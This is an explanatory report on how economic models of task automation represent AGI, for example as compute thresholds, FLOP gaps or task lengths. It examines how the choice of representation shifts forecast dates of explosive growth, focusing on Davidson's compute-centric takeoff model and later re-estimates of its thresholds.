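# How AGI is represented in economic models of task automation, and how that choice moves the date of faster growth

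## What a task-automation growth model has to be told about AGI

Economic models of task automation treat production as a large collection of tasks, and artificial intelligence (AI) as a technology that takes over more of those tasks from human workers as it improves. Economists use these models to study how the spread of AI might change output and investment. As in ordinary growth theory, people save part of what the economy produces, and the savings buy machines and computers that raise production in later years. Much public discussion of AI is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system that can do any task a human worker can do. The term has no settled definition, and to use it in a growth model, the modeller must first express it as a number or a function, which this report calls the encoding of AGI.

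Most of the recent models share the same causal chain. Developers spend money on chips and research to get computation. Part of the computation trains AI systems, which determines what the systems can do. Another part runs the trained systems, which determines how much work they do. Human and machine work then combine with buildings and equipment to produce output, and some of the output pays for more chips and research. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, sets out the whole chain in equations and gives a default value for almost every parameter.

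A modeller can represent a milestone such as AGI at several points in the chain, as an amount of training computation, a property of the tasks AI can do, or the cost of running an AI worker. The modeller cannot represent it as a level of output, because output comes at the end of the chain and is what the modeller wants to learn.

### From compute to the automated share

The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one arithmetic step on a computer. *GATE* estimates that the largest training run at the start of 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer steps. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying physical computation by algorithmic efficiency, and its unit is the effective FLOP (eFLOP). If efficiency equals 1 at the start of 2025, a later run of 10²⁶ physical FLOP with algorithms four times as efficient counts as 4 × 10²⁶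 eFLOP. Modellers usually describe these quantities in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. The base year matters when comparing models, because an eFLOP in a model that starts in 2025 is a different unit from an eFLOP in a model that starts earlier.

The main evidence for representing the state of AI with one number is the discovery of scaling laws, simple formulas that predict a system's performance from a few quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. Studies of algorithmic progress have also found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance has halved every 8 to 16 months, depending on the study. These findings concern scores on machine-learning tests, and extending them to economically useful tasks is an assumption.

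Even within machine learning, effective compute is a rough single index. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several estimates of algorithmic progress, including one from researchers who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for an efficiency gain of about 6,930 times between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training, and a factor of only about 2.6 was independent of scale. If that is right, the number of eFLOP in a physical FLOP depends on the size of the training run, and a fixed conversion rate can mislead a modeller who extrapolates over many orders of magnitude. Effective compute also leaves out data and does not separate more efficient ways of doing old tasks from new abilities. Epoch's researchers concede both points in *GATE* but keep the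 measure because few other quantities predict AI progress as well.

The next link is the automated share, *f*, which is the fraction of tasks that AI can perform. Models usually place all tasks on a line from 0 to 1, ordered by how difficult they are for AI. AI can perform every task below a boundary on this line, and the boundary rises as effective compute grows. The automation function gives the boundary's position for each level of compute. Full automation occurs when *f* reaches 1, and in most of these models that point represents AGI.

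At least in models where every task starts with the same number of workers, *f* measures tasks by the labour they absorb, so *f* = 0.3 means AI can do the tasks that took up 30% of working time at the outset. It includes every task AI can do, whether or not anyone finds it worthwhile to use AI for it. Nobody observes *f* directly. Tadepalli points out that even for the narrow field of AI research, there is no complete list of tasks and no record of which ones AI has taken over.

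### From the automated share to output

Once AI can do a task, the models measure how much of it AI does in digital workers, meaning the number of humans who would do the same amount. This number is the computation devoted to running AI on the task divided by the computation needed to match one human worker. With the default values in *GATE*, matching one worker takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP a year on the easiest tasks and about 10²⁴ on the hardest. The running capacity assumed for the start of 2025, 10²⁸ eFLOP a year, would therefore supply ten trillion digital workers on the easiest tasks, or ten thousand on the hardest if AI could do them at all. A system that can do every task could thus exist for some time before there was enough hardware to run it in numbers that matter for the economy.

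On an automated task, human and digital workers simply add up. Across tasks the models do not allow this, because a surplus of one kind of work is a poor replacement for a shortage of another. Extra accounting does little for a hospital that has run out of nurses. The standard way to express this is a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula, which combines the amounts of all tasks into one quantity, the labour composite *T*:

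$$T=\left(\int_0^1 T_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Here *Tᵢ* is the total amount of task *i* done by humans and digital workers, and the integral adds up over all tasks. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When ρ is negative, σ lies between 0 and 1, the tasks are complements, and the scarce ones limit the total. The closer σ is to 0, the more the scarcest task determines the composite. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after Baumol's observation that sectors with slow productivity growth come to dominate costs.

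In an example from *GATE*, the effect is strong enough that unlimited labour on a third of all tasks little more than doubles the labour composite. The example sets ρ = −0.5, so σ is two thirds, and starts with one unit of labour on every task, which makes the composite 1. If a third of the tasks then get unlimited labour and the workers on the other tasks stay where they are, the automated third drops out of the integral, because an infinite amount raised to a negative power is zero. The remaining two thirds of tasks still contribute 1 each, so the composite is (2/3) to the power 1/ρ, or (2/3)⁻², which is 2.25. The paper's parameter table applies the 2.25 to total output, but by the paper's own equations it applies to the labour composite. Output rises by less at first because it also depends on capital.

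The example keeps workers in their old jobs. Suppose instead that people whose tasks AI has taken over move to the tasks that remain. If there are *L* human workers and a share *f* of tasks is automated, each remaining task gets *L*/(1 − *f*) workers. With unlimited digital workers the automated tasks drop out of the integral as before, which leaves

$$T_{\max}=\left[(1-f)\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}=L\,(1-f)^{(1-\rho)/\rho}=L\,(1-f)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

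Without automation the composite equals *L*, so the factor (1 − *f*) to the power −1/(1 − σ) is the largest multiple of its starting value that the labour composite can reach at a given automated share, however cheap AI labour becomes. Tadepalli proves the same bound for the output of AI research, which has the same CES form in that model. In the example with a third of tasks automated, letting workers move between tasks raises the result from 2.25 to about 3.4.

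The table gives the ceiling at ρ = −0.65, the default in *GATE*. The last column converts the third column into output, using *GATE*'s default capital exponent of 0.35 and holding capital fixed.

| Automated share *f* | Ceiling on labour composite, workers stay put | Ceiling on labour composite, workers move | Ceiling on output, workers move, capital fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
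| 0.5 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 345 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 1,200 | 119,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | none | none | none |

Automating the first half of all tasks can raise the composite almost sixfold. Going from half to nine tenths can raise it about a further sixtyfold. At full automation the ceiling disappears, because no task depends on a fixed supply of humans. An economy can then accumulate labour by investing, as it accumulates machines. This happens at no other value of *f*, which is why so many of the models use full automation to represent AGI.

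The large entries assume unlimited digital workers, so they should not be read as forecasts. The composite can never exceed the total number of workers, human and digital. With a world labour force of 3.6 billion, a 345-fold composite would require at least 1.2 trillion digital workers. When a high share of tasks is automated, a shortage of computation for running AI may well limit the composite long before a shortage of humans does.

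The numbers also depend heavily on σ, for which the evidence is indirect. The default ρ of −0.65 comes from estimates that put σ between 0.45 and 0.87. Those estimates measure how easily capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole, rather than how easily one labour task replaces another. *GATE* lets users set ρ anywhere from −5 to −0.2. With half of all tasks automated, the ceiling on the composite is 2.3 at ρ = −5 and 64 at ρ = −0.2. According to Tadepalli, calibrated growth models mostly use σ between 0.5 and 0.67, which narrows the ceiling at the halfway point to between 4 and 8. Modellers draw on much the same aggregate estimates, so their agreement is weak evidence that the true σ lies in this narrower range.

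### What counts as faster growth

Questions about AGI are usually about growth, which depends on how quickly the economy reaches the output ceiling as well as how high the ceiling is. At *f* = 0.5, the ceiling is 3.1. If the economy moves from no automation to that ceiling over twenty years, output grows by about 6% a year. If the move takes four years, output grows by 33% a year, but the burst then ends unless automation continues. A model therefore needs the path of the automated share over time, not just its value at one date.

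A growth acceleration is a lasting rise in the growth rate of output above its historical trend. How large the rise must be is a matter of choice, and the most common choice is explosive growth. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), written for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined this as growth of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, above 30% a year. According to Davidson's summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. The 30% threshold comes from asking whether growth could be ten times faster, with a doubling every two to three years.

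*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) keeps the 30% threshold but requires gross world product to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. A 40% rebound after a disaster had shrunk the world economy would therefore not qualify. The paper also defines output as what statistical agencies would measure under good conditions, which excludes gains that no statistic captures.

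The 30% threshold is a round number, ten times the recent norm, and has no special significance in any model. A lasting rise in growth from 3% to 6% would be a historic acceleration but fall far short of it. Other theorists reserve "explosive" for growth that keeps accelerating without limit, so the same word can describe different growth paths.

The bar can be put in terms of tasks. With the default values behind the table, unlimited digital workers and fixed capital, the ceiling on output rises by 30% a year whenever the share of tasks left to humans shrinks by about 15% a year. That means automating 13 or 14 percentage points of all tasks in a year when humans still do 90% of them, but only one and a half points when they do 10%. Small steps in *f* affect growth most in the last stretch before full automation, and the shape of the automation function there greatly influences the date at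 which a model crosses the bar.

After full automation, growth depends on how cheaply the economy can make more digital workers. Erdil and Besiroglu model a simple economy with no technological progress, in which AI replaces human labour completely and people invest a share *s* of output in capital and digital workers. Growth exceeds 30% a year if a digital worker costs no more than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7). They put the cost at about $15,000, based on hardware prices at the time and a rough estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that cost, a saving rate of about 20% is enough, which is close to what Western countries have saved in the past. The result depends on AI software being as efficient as the brain, and the brain estimate is very uncertain. This calculation uses the running cost of an AI worker where other models use a training threshold.

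### The kinds of encoding

None of the usual encodings is a date. Each becomes one only when the model also has a path for effective compute, or for whatever measure of technology drives automation. Five kinds recur in the literature:

- A compute threshold is a single number, the AGI training requirement: the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all the tasks the model covers.
- A threshold with a gap adds a second number, the FLOP gap, which is the distance in OOMs between that requirement and the lower level of compute at which automation starts to matter; *GATE* belongs here, with a starting share of automated tasks as a third input.
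- An upper limit on complexity ranks tasks by how hard they are and places AGI at the point where AI can do the most complex task that humans perform.
- A share that never reaches 1 lets automation come ever closer to completion without arriving, so that the path contains no AGI point at all.
- A task length is the time a skilled human needs for the longest task AI can complete, and it yields an automated share once the modeller knows how working time divides among short and long tasks; in Tadepalli's baseline for AI research, each doubling of the length automates about 60% of the work still left to humans.

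## Davidson's takeoff model: a compute threshold and a gap below it

The simplest way to represent AGI in a forecast is as a single amount of training computation. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did this in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". Cotra wanted to know when developers would be able to afford transformative AI, meaning software that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold if people used it wherever it was profitable. This definition is based on economic effects, but the calculation required a number of FLOP, which Cotra derived from biology.

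### Cotra's single threshold

A human brain may perform something like 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, give or take a few orders of magnitude. Over the first thirty years of life, or about a billion seconds, this adds up to 10²⁴ FLOP, the starting point for Cotra's lowest estimate. The highest estimate, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, counts the computation of all nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra gave most of the weight to estimates in between, for training an artificial neural network that uses roughly as much computation per second as a brain. These depend strongly on the horizon length, which is how long the network has to run for each piece of training data. A horizon of months requires far more computation than a horizon of seconds. Cotra's median, after weighting the estimates by plausibility, was about 10³⁵ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020.

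To turn the threshold into a date, Cotra extrapolated three trends: cheaper computation, better algorithms and larger budgets for the biggest training run. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the year when their combined effect crosses the threshold. In this framework, a system trained with a tenth of the required computation neither raises output nor helps anyone design a chip, so weaker systems cannot change the date. In effect, the automated share of tasks is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it. The framework can therefore date AGI, but it contains no growth path leading up to it.

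### Two thresholds and the curve between them

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept Cotra's threshold and added a second, lower one to estimate how long takeoff would last. He defined takeoff as the period between AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them.

The upper threshold is the AGI training requirement. Davidson started from Cotra's probability distribution, raised it by one OOM because doing every cognitive task is a higher bar than transformative AI, and cut the probability that training needs more computation than evolution did from 10% to 4%. The resulting median is 10³⁶ eFLOP. An eFLOP is a FLOP used with 2020 algorithms, so Davidson's median estimate is that experts in 2020 could have trained AGI with 10³⁶ FLOP and two to five years to experiment. The page of simulation results, *Monte Carlo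 analysis*, gives the same number in terms of 2022 algorithms. At the rate of algorithmic progress Davidson assumes, the discrepancy is about a quarter of an OOM, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

The lower threshold, for 20% of tasks, is 10³² eFLOP. The FLOP gap is the distance between the lower and upper thresholds, 4 OOMs by default. This distance is absolute, whereas *GATE* uses a relative one. The choice of 20% is admittedly arbitrary. Davidson thought that a single success such as automated driving might be enough to reach 5%, and that by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. 20% of tasks corresponds to about $10 trillion a year, because world output was about $100 trillion and roughly half went to labour.

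A formula in the model's code sets the rest of the automation function. It divides effective compute into steps, each a factor equal to the seventh root of the gap, or about 3.7 when the gap is 10,000. Automation begins ten and a half steps below the AGI requirement, reaches 20% at seven steps below, and reaches 50% at four. Between these points, the automated share rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. The table shows the result for the default settings and for a variant with harder final tasks.

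| Share of cognitive tasks AI can perform | eFLOP needed, default (requirement 10³⁶, gap 4 OOMs) | eFLOP needed, variant (requirement 10³⁹, gap 7 OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 10^30.0 | 10^28.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 20% | 10^32.0 | 10^32.0 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35.0 |
| 100% | 10^36.0 | 10^39.0 |

In the default settings, each order of magnitude (OOM) of additional effective compute automates about 10 percentage points of tasks at first and about 22 points in the second half. Automating the last tenth of all tasks takes less than half an OOM. Because the ceiling on output rises most steeply over that last tenth, growth accelerates more abruptly than it would if those tasks took more compute to automate.

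As the variant shows, if a modeller decides that the hardest tasks need 10³⁹ eFLOP but keeps the estimate for 20%, the formula makes the easiest tasks easier. In the simulation, the first surge of AI investment then arrives about two and a half years sooner. Davidson defended this by arguing that if tasks lie close together in difficulty above the 20% mark, they probably lie close together below it too. That is a reasonable guess, but the assumption is not visible in the two headline parameters.

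### Which tasks count, and what "readily" means

The full *Takeoff speeds report* defines a cognitive task as any part of someone's work that a person could do remotely or that takes place in the human brain. This covers nearly all office work and much of what a plumber does, such as looking at a leak, choosing a repair and deciding on the next movement, but not the movement itself. The report weights each task by its share of what people earned in 2020, where earnings from a task are the time people spent on it multiplied by their hourly pay.

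AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the necessary engineering and rearrange their workflows, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. The task counts whether or not they actually do this, but not if AI could perform it only after years of adaptation. By this standard, Davidson judged in 2023 that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. Estimates of the AI market ran from $10 billion to $100 billion, while automating 1% of tasks would have added about $500 billion a year to output.

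In the model, a task counts as automated only when AI can do it and there is enough computing capacity to replace every human doing it. The capacity requirement adds little delay in the simulations, where the median year is 2043.2 for AGI and 2043.3 for full automation. On Davidson's other assumptions, a system that takes 10³⁶ eFLOP to train and 10¹⁶ eFLOP per second to run would arrive when there was enough computation to run about ten trillion copies.

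The model's task list is fixed as of 2020, although economies keep creating new tasks. Davidson suggests that anyone who expects many new tasks that AI cannot do should raise the AGI requirement to cover them and lower the substitution parameter. The requirement then depends on when AGI arrives, since a later arrival leaves more time for new tasks to appear, so the modeller has to guess part of the answer before running the model.

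### How automation feeds back into compute

Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three quantities, so their growth rates add up:

$$E=S\times H\times D,\qquad g_E=g_S+g_H+g_D$$

Here *S* is the efficiency of the algorithms, *H* is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, and *D* is the number of dollars spent on the run. Davidson estimated from historical data that *H* doubles about five times for each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research, and that *S* doubles about 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative spending on software research.

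In Davidson's model, spending on AI grows faster once AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, when investors and governments "wake up" to its potential. The people and equipment in hardware research then grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and the workforce in software research by 25% instead of 20%. The fraction of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap, after which spending on the run doubles about every three years. Davidson concedes that these assumptions are makeshift, because the model does not represent anyone's incentive to invest.

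In a simple version of the calculation, with human investment alone, effective compute grows by 0.7 OOMs a year at first and by 0.4 OOMs a year once the fraction of chips has stopped rising. Crossing 4 OOMs takes about 8 years. In the full simulation, which includes more obstacles, it takes about 12 years.

AI's own work then shortens the time needed to cross the gap. At every step, the simulation uses the largest training run so far to set the share of tasks that are automated. It does this for the whole economy and, with slightly lower requirements, for hardware and software research. Humans move to the tasks that remain. If AI only matches the human output per task, automating a share *f* multiplies total output by 1/(1 − *f*). With unlimited digital workers and the default ρ of −0.5, the multiple is 1/(1 − *f*)³, the ceiling derived earlier for workers who move between tasks. Automating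 half of research tasks therefore multiplies research effort by between two and eight. Better chips and algorithms, together with higher output to pay for them, make the next training run larger, and the automated share rises again. This loop shortens takeoff from about 12 years to about 5.

In the model, some production tasks can be done only by capital, meaning machines and equipment, and not by humans or AI. Automating all cognitive work therefore does not immediately remove the limit on output. With unlimited AGIs and no extra capital, world output would rise about sixfold according to Davidson's summary, or about fourfold according to *Takeoff speeds report*, and then stop rising until people had built more capital or improved technology. Hardware research would speed up about a hundredfold on the same assumption. Davidson calls these numbers a wild guess. In software research, the computation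 available for experiments has the same role as capital.

### The evidence for a gap of four OOMs

The FLOP gap is a judgement based on weak evidence, and Davidson considers anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. One constraint comes from the AGI requirement itself. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Davidson thought that even a run 300 times larger, at about 10²⁷, would not produce AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. If AGI needs 10³⁶, the gap must then be less than 9 OOMs. (The summary also gives 7.5 OOMs as the distance from 3 × 10²⁴ to 10³⁶, but the distance is 11.5.)

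Experience with language models suggests a gap of about 5 OOMs. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might lead from 20% of tasks to all of them. Extrapolations also suggested that language models would solve some benchmarks with 4 OOMs less computation than others. Tasks in the economy are more varied than benchmarks, so the real gap could well be wider. If a horizon of ten seconds is enough for the first 20% of tasks but the rest need a horizon of a month, the difference in horizon length alone accounts for 5 OOMs.

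Evidence from brain size suggests a much smaller gap. Among humans, a 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 more IQ points. If this relationship held far beyond the human range, a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points, which Davidson takes to be enough to cross the gap. A neural network ten times as large needs perhaps a hundred times as much training computation, so the gap would be 2 OOMs. Practical difficulties also point to a smaller gap. Firms often have to redesign a whole job before they can automate part of it, so AI that is good enough to justify the redesign may not be far from AI that can do the whole job.

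An unnamed reviewer of the draft, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, thought the gap was probably the most important input and objected to how Davidson combined this evidence. The gap is meant to measure how much harder the hardest useful tasks are for AI than the easiest. The reviewer argued that how quickly AI improves at one task is weak evidence of this difference, since AI had already passed the whole human range in some fields and barely entered it in others. Brain size and IQ give at best a lower bound, because using them assumes a single scale of difficulty for all tasks, when some human skills may be much harder for AI than others. The reviewer also treated the 4 OOMs between benchmarks as a lower bound, and added that the total could exceed 8 if some tasks need reinforcement learning, which can add another 4 OOMs.

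Davidson accepts that the comparison with brains leaves out AI's uneven strengths. The published summary still gives 4 OOMs as the best guess, on the grounds that a gap much larger than 5 would fit poorly with how IQ varies with brain size. The reviewer's logic seems sound, because a lower bound of 2 OOMs isn't evidence against a gap of 6. The practical difficulties of partial automation are a better reason for a small gap, but nobody has measured how much they matter.

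### The published dates and the path of output

Davidson and Epoch ran the simulation 10,000 times, drawing each parameter from a range. They discarded draws which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This lowered the median gap to 3.3 OOMs. These are the results as published in 2023, from *Monte Carlo analysis*:

| Result | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
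|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks | 2027.7 | 2038.3 | 2088.2 |
| Year AI can automate 100% | 2029.6 | 2043.3 | 2100 or later |
| Years between the two | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Years from 5% to 20% growth of world output | 0.7 | 2.4 | 12.2 |

The median dates are five years apart, but the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years. These figures are compatible because the difference between two medians is generally not the median of the differences, and because the takeoff figures exclude the 11% of runs that do not reach full automation before 2100. Davidson's personal estimate, which allows for what the model omits, had a similar median of 3 years but wider tails, with a 10% chance of less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance of more than 20.

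The presentation *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* reproduces the central estimate by dividing the size of the gap by the speed of crossing it. A gap of 3.5 OOMs, crossed at 1.3 OOMs a year, takes about 3 years. The aggressive case has a gap of 1 OOM crossed at 2 OOMs a year, which takes half a year. The conservative case has a gap of 8 OOMs crossed at half an OOM a year, which takes 16 years. Most of the spread comes from the size of the gap, which varies by a factor of eight, while the speed varies by a factor of four.

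The dates depend even more on how much compute AGI requires. When Davidson reran the simulations with a median requirement of about 10³¹ eFLOP, the date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2034 and the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years. Other researchers have since re-estimated the requirement.

In the model, growth of world output accelerates before full automation. Davidson reports output's doubling time at several points before that date, and the last column below converts these doubling times into annual growth rates.

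| Years before full automation | Median doubling time of world output, in years | Equivalent annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 8.4 | 8.6% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 170% |

Ten years before full automation, growth is still close to its recent norm. It crosses the 30% threshold for explosive growth roughly two years before AI can do every cognitive task, so with this encoding, dating the acceleration to the arrival of AGI places it about two years too late.

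The growth rates are probably too high, as Davidson acknowledges, because the model assumes firms use AI as soon as it is profitable. But the model also leaves out a source of faster growth, since AI speeds up research only on hardware and software. Other technology improves at its old pace however many digital researchers there are.

*Takeoff speeds report* also considers a measure of takeoff that avoids fixed thresholds for growth. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had called takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Takeoff is slow by this measure in 74% of the simulations, although the median run takes only about three years to go from 20% to full automation. The four-year doubling can overlap with this rise in automation, so capabilities may still improve quickly when takeoff is slow by Christiano's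 measure.

### Why partial automation brings AGI forward

In Cotra's framework, a higher compute requirement for AGI means a later date, and systems below that requirement don't affect it. In Davidson's model, weaker systems also do useful work, so the date depends on how early they start as well. For a given AGI requirement, a wider gap means they start with less compute.

Suppose effective compute stands at 10²⁸ eFLOP and AGI needs 10³⁶. Compute grows by half an OOM a year until AI can do 20% of tasks, and 2.5 times as fast afterwards. If the gap between that point and AGI is 4 OOMs, AI takes 8 years to reach 20% of tasks and another 3.2 to reach AGI, for a total of 11.2 years. If the gap is 2 OOMs, the two phases take 12 and 1.6 years, for a total of 13.6. The narrower gap therefore shortens takeoff by 1.6 years but delays AGI by 2.4. Similarly, in the full simulation, AGI arrives about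 three years later for every two years cut from takeoff.

Davidson compares single runs of the model with Cotra's framework at three levels of the AGI requirement:

| AGI requirement (eFLOP) | FLOP gap (OOMs) | Cotra's framework: transformative AI | Davidson's model: full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

The two date columns describe different milestones. Full automation is the more demanding one, so comparing dates for the same milestone would show a larger shift. Raising the requirement by 6 OOMs delays the date by 19 years in Cotra's framework and by 12 in Davidson's. The delay is shorter in Davidson's partly because he widens the gap along with the requirement. The compute at which AI can do 20% of tasks therefore rises by only 3 OOMs, from 10³⁰ to 10³³, and the help from weaker systems is delayed less than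 AGI would otherwise be.

Davidson attributes about six years of the shift to the work of pre-AGI systems and about two to faster growth in the share of world output spent on training. Other changes, such as modelling obstacles in research more explicitly, move the date later.

The link between a slow takeoff and an early AGI holds only if everything else stays the same, but whatever slows takeoff may also delay AGI. If partial automation proves hard because firms cannot reorganise their work or developers lack suitable training data, the same obstacles could reduce the returns on early systems and discourage investment. The model sets the gap and the other parameters independently, so changing one does not show what would happen if several changed together.

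### Other objections and Davidson's answers

The central results measure what AI can do by its training computation, but a trained system can often do better if it has more time to think or produces many answers and picks the best. The reviewer found that this trade-off between training and running computation was switched off in the draft model, and thought the evidence for it was too strong to ignore. Davidson largely agreed. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and selecting one helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Because the world would have a lot of spare computation for running AI by the time AGI was close, Davidson estimated that the trade-off could lower the training requirement for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs or more. Including it brings the best-guess date forward by about five years. That is almost as large as the effect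 of all the work done by pre-AGI systems, so a fixed training threshold leaves out an important source of AI capability.

Davidson calculates effective compute by multiplying physical computation by a software factor that is the same at every scale. The reviewer objected to this, citing research in which the advantage of the transformer, the design behind current language models, over an older design grew with the size of the training run. The objection resembles the finding in Tadepalli's collection of estimates that much algorithmic progress depends on scale. Extrapolating the transformer's advantage from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would multiply the gain from this one change by about 150. Three further changes of that kind would make the model underestimate algorithmic progress by a factor of several million. The extrapolation covers twelve orders of magnitude and starts from one comparison, so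 the size of the error is very uncertain, but correcting it would make the predicted date of AGI earlier.

Deployment is another weak point. Davidson's definition of "readily" covers part of the delay by allowing firms up to a year to adapt, and he treats practical difficulties as a reason to choose a smaller gap. The reviewer doubted that a smaller gap can stand in for a delay. Both shorten takeoff as the model measures it, but growth can keep accelerating only if the time between invention and use shrinks towards zero, so a fixed delay would stop the acceleration. Davidson answered that delays should be short in AI research and chip production, which matter most for further progress, because these activities are less regulated and don't deal directly with customers. This answer supports the forecast of capabilities more than the forecast of world output, because most output comes from industries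 where AI would have to deal with customers and regulators.

The model cannot represent sudden advances. The reviewer thought that a new technique, comparable to getting language models to reason step by step, might lead to AGI within a few years, and that a smooth measure of algorithmic efficiency could not capture it. Davidson gave about a 6% probability to a jump near the human level equivalent to more than ten years of earlier progress, and added about 10 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year. Some readers distrusted any forecast of technology from research spending. Davidson replied that their position was valid, but that anyone who wanted to use the method could hardly do much better, and that the simulations allowed for wide uncertainty in the returns to research.

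The reviewer also asked for the model to be tested against events, for example by starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with the following decade, but acknowledged that Davidson had probably fitted some parameters to that decade. The reviewer also suggested repeating the analysis with tasks weighted by their value in 2000 or 2010. Machine translation, for example, has a low weight in 2020 partly because computers had already made translation cheap. If the forecast changed much with the base year, the 20% milestone would depend more on the choice of weights than on what AI could do.

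## Davidson's model with the threshold re-estimated

By early 2025, AI developers were increasing effective compute much faster than Davidson had assumed two years earlier, and AI tools were doing some of the work of AI researchers. Epoch put an interactive version of Davidson's model online, so anyone can enter such changes. Its best-guess settings give full automation in 2040, three years before the median of the 10,000 simulations. Three readers who changed the inputs or the code tried AGI requirements from 3 × 10²⁹ to 10³⁹ eFLOP.

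### Turning orders of magnitude into years

If effective compute grows by a constant factor *g* each year, the time needed to cross a distance of *G* OOMs is

$$t=\frac{G}{\log_{10} g}$$

When effective compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, roughly the rate in Davidson's original settings, each OOM takes two and a half years; when it grows by a factor of 12, each takes about eleven months. Changing the AGI requirement by 4 OOMs therefore moves the date by about 10 years at the slower rate and about 3.7 years at the faster one.

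The formula leaves out feedback from AI to investment and research. Davidson's post on the model, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, roughly indicates how much that matters. He expected growth of more than 5 times a year once AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks, and thought 100 times a year was possible. Growing by 4 OOMs would take 5.7 years at 5 times a year, or 2 years at 100 times a year.

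### Inferring the requirement from what AI can already do

Davidson based his estimate of the compute needed for AGI mainly on comparisons with the brain and evolution. In early 2025, an analyst who considered his model the best available tool for forecasting takeoff replaced that estimate with one inferred from existing AI systems. The analyst put the effective compute of the best systems of late 2024 at about 10²⁷ eFLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms, and estimated that these systems could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development, with a plausible range of 1% to 10%. In Davidson's automation function, automating all tasks takes about 6 OOMs more compute than automating 1% of them. The analyst used this function to extrapolate to full automation and got a requirement of 2 × 10³² eFLOP, almost 4 OOMs below Davidson's 10³⁶.

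The compute estimate is most reliable for Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published the model's size and the amount of training data. For OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the analyst had to guess the size from the prices customers paid.

The estimate of 2.5% is much weaker. It draws on tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. In one set of research engineering problems, the best systems of late 2024 matched human experts who had worked for about four hours, although humans gained more from extra time. Epoch also interviewed AI researchers, who disagreed about when AI would automate much of their work but agreed that software engineering would come first. None of this measures a share of tasks. As a rough check, the analyst thought researchers would probably pay more than $500 a month for AI help with their core tasks. That amount is about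 1% of a $500,000 salary, so the check supports the lower end of the range at best.

The second change concerned growth. Epoch's newer data showed that each year developers used 4 to 5 times as much physical computation in training as the year before, while algorithms became about 3 times as efficient, which together give the figure of about 12 times a year. To reproduce the algorithmic part in Davidson's model, the analyst kept his returns to software research at 1.25 and made the inputs to that research grow 2.4-fold every year, because 2.4 to the power 1.25 is about 3. Nobody had observed inputs growing that fast, and ten years of such growth would multiply them by about 6,000, so the setting can only describe a short period.

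The table shows the effects of the two changes separately. The middle columns use the formula above, starting from 10²⁷ eFLOP at the end of 2024, with no feedbacks. The last column gives the dates from the interactive model.

| Settings | OOMs to go | Years at constant growth | Date at constant growth | Date in the interactive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 10³⁶ eFLOP, 2.5 times a year | 9.0 | 22.6 | 2047 | 2040 |
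| Lower requirement only: 2 × 10³² eFLOP | 5.3 | 13.3 | 2038 | 2032 |
| Faster growth only: 12 times a year | 9.0 | 8.3 | 2033 | late 2034 |
| Both changes | 5.3 | 4.9 | late 2029 | late 2028 |

The analyst attributed about half of the total shift to faster growth. That is right if growth changes first. Faster growth then moves the date from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower requirement moves it to late 2028. If the requirement changes first, it accounts for eight years of the shift and faster growth for only about three. There is no single correct split, because the number of years saved by lowering the requirement by an order of magnitude depends on the growth rate.

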